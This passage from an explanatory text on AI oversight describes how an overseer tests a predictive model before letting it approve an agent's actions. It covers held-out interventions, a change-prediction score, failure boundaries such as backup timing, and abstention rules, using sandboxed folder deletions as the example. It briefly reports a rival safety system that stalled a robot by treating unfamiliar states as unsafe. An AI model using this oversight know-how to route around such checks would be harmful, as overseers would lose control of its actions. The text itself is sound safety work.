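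Liu and Chen also tried to make the model simulate a disc in a different position by editing the model's internal state. The resulting rollouts passed the basic accuracy test for all three trained models, but so did rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random edit of the same size. The test was therefore too easy to show that the intended edit had worked.

Vakalis found the opposite problem by comparing predictions with a baseline that assumes no effect. Three versions of a model of a running robot did worse than this baseline at predicting how changing an action would affect the robot's speed. The overall change they predicted resembled the real one, but the part that concerned speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the real change.

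The following procedure combines these lessons with the edited earthquakes of the lamp study and the independently varied CO₂ of the climate study.

1. List the interventions that matter, the outcomes to predict and how far ahead to predict them, before looking at any of the model's answers.
2. Hold some interventions out entirely, from training, tuning and calibration alike. Vary the others independently of one another.
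3. Confirm that the real effect is large enough to measure. Vakalis does not score a model's predictions unless this check succeeds.
4. Run the real system from the same starting state with and without the intervention, and compare the real change Δ with the predicted change Δ̂:

   score = 1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ².

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts no change scores 0. The overseer should look for the failure boundaries of these actions and test on both sides of each, then use the results to set a range of conditions beyond which the model must abstain. Where theory gives a limit on extrapolation, as it does for the time-step error of some recurrent networks, the overseer should include that limit too.

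### Deleting a folder in a sandbox

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder to free disk space. The overseer wants a model to predict which files will be lost for good and which programs will fail within the next hour. Three conditions seem likely to matter: whether the latest backup is newer than the latest change to the folder, whether a running program uses the folder, and whether other folders contain links to files inside it. The overseer tests all eight combinations of these conditions, each on many folders. The training data includes no folders whose files are linked from other folders.

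For each trial, the overseer saves a copy of the machine, deletes the folder in a sandbox, and records what is missing and what has failed an hour later. The overseer then restores the copy and runs the same hour without deleting the folder. A program that fails in both runs was not broken by the deletion. If both runs use the same random seeds, the overseer can answer even the strict counterfactual question by comparing them.

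One failure boundary is the time of the last backup. If a file is deleted, a change made a minute before the backup can be recovered, but a change made a minute after it is lost. A model that has learned "there is a backup, so deletion is safe" will predict no loss in either case. Trials with backups that are hours out of date would also reveal this mistake, but pairs of trials just before and after the boundary show how precisely the model locates it.

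Suppose the model is right in all 300 trials on folders with no links, no running programs and an up-to-date backup, but fails to predict a broken program in 12 of 40 trials on folders with links. If the 300 folders resemble those the agent usually deletes, the model's error rate on such folders is probably below 1%, and because they are backed up, a mistake would usually waste time rather than lose data. The overseer could let the model approve these deletions and make it abstain on folders with links. The model should also abstain on any other combination of conditions where it has not done equally well in enough trials.

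The overseer should decide whether to abstain using facts it can check without the model. A short script can list links, running programs and backup times. Asking the model whether the folder has links would be much less safe, because a model that has stopped tracking a link will also output that there is none.

Abstaining can keep a system from finishing its task. In Cao and Bansal's simulated tests, a rival safety system that treated unfamiliar states as unsafe had the fewest failures after conditions changed, but it often left the robot stalled. With software, the overseer can run each excluded deletion in the sandbox before approving it, which is slower than asking a model but doesn't stop the work. Training the model on folders with links could reduce the number of these cases, but links would then no longer be a held-out test. The overseer would need another untrained condition, such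 as protected files, to test how the model handles unfamiliar cases.

The sandbox copies only one machine, so it won't show failures in a program on another machine that reads the folder over the network. Shared folders therefore belong outside the range, however well the model does in the sandbox.
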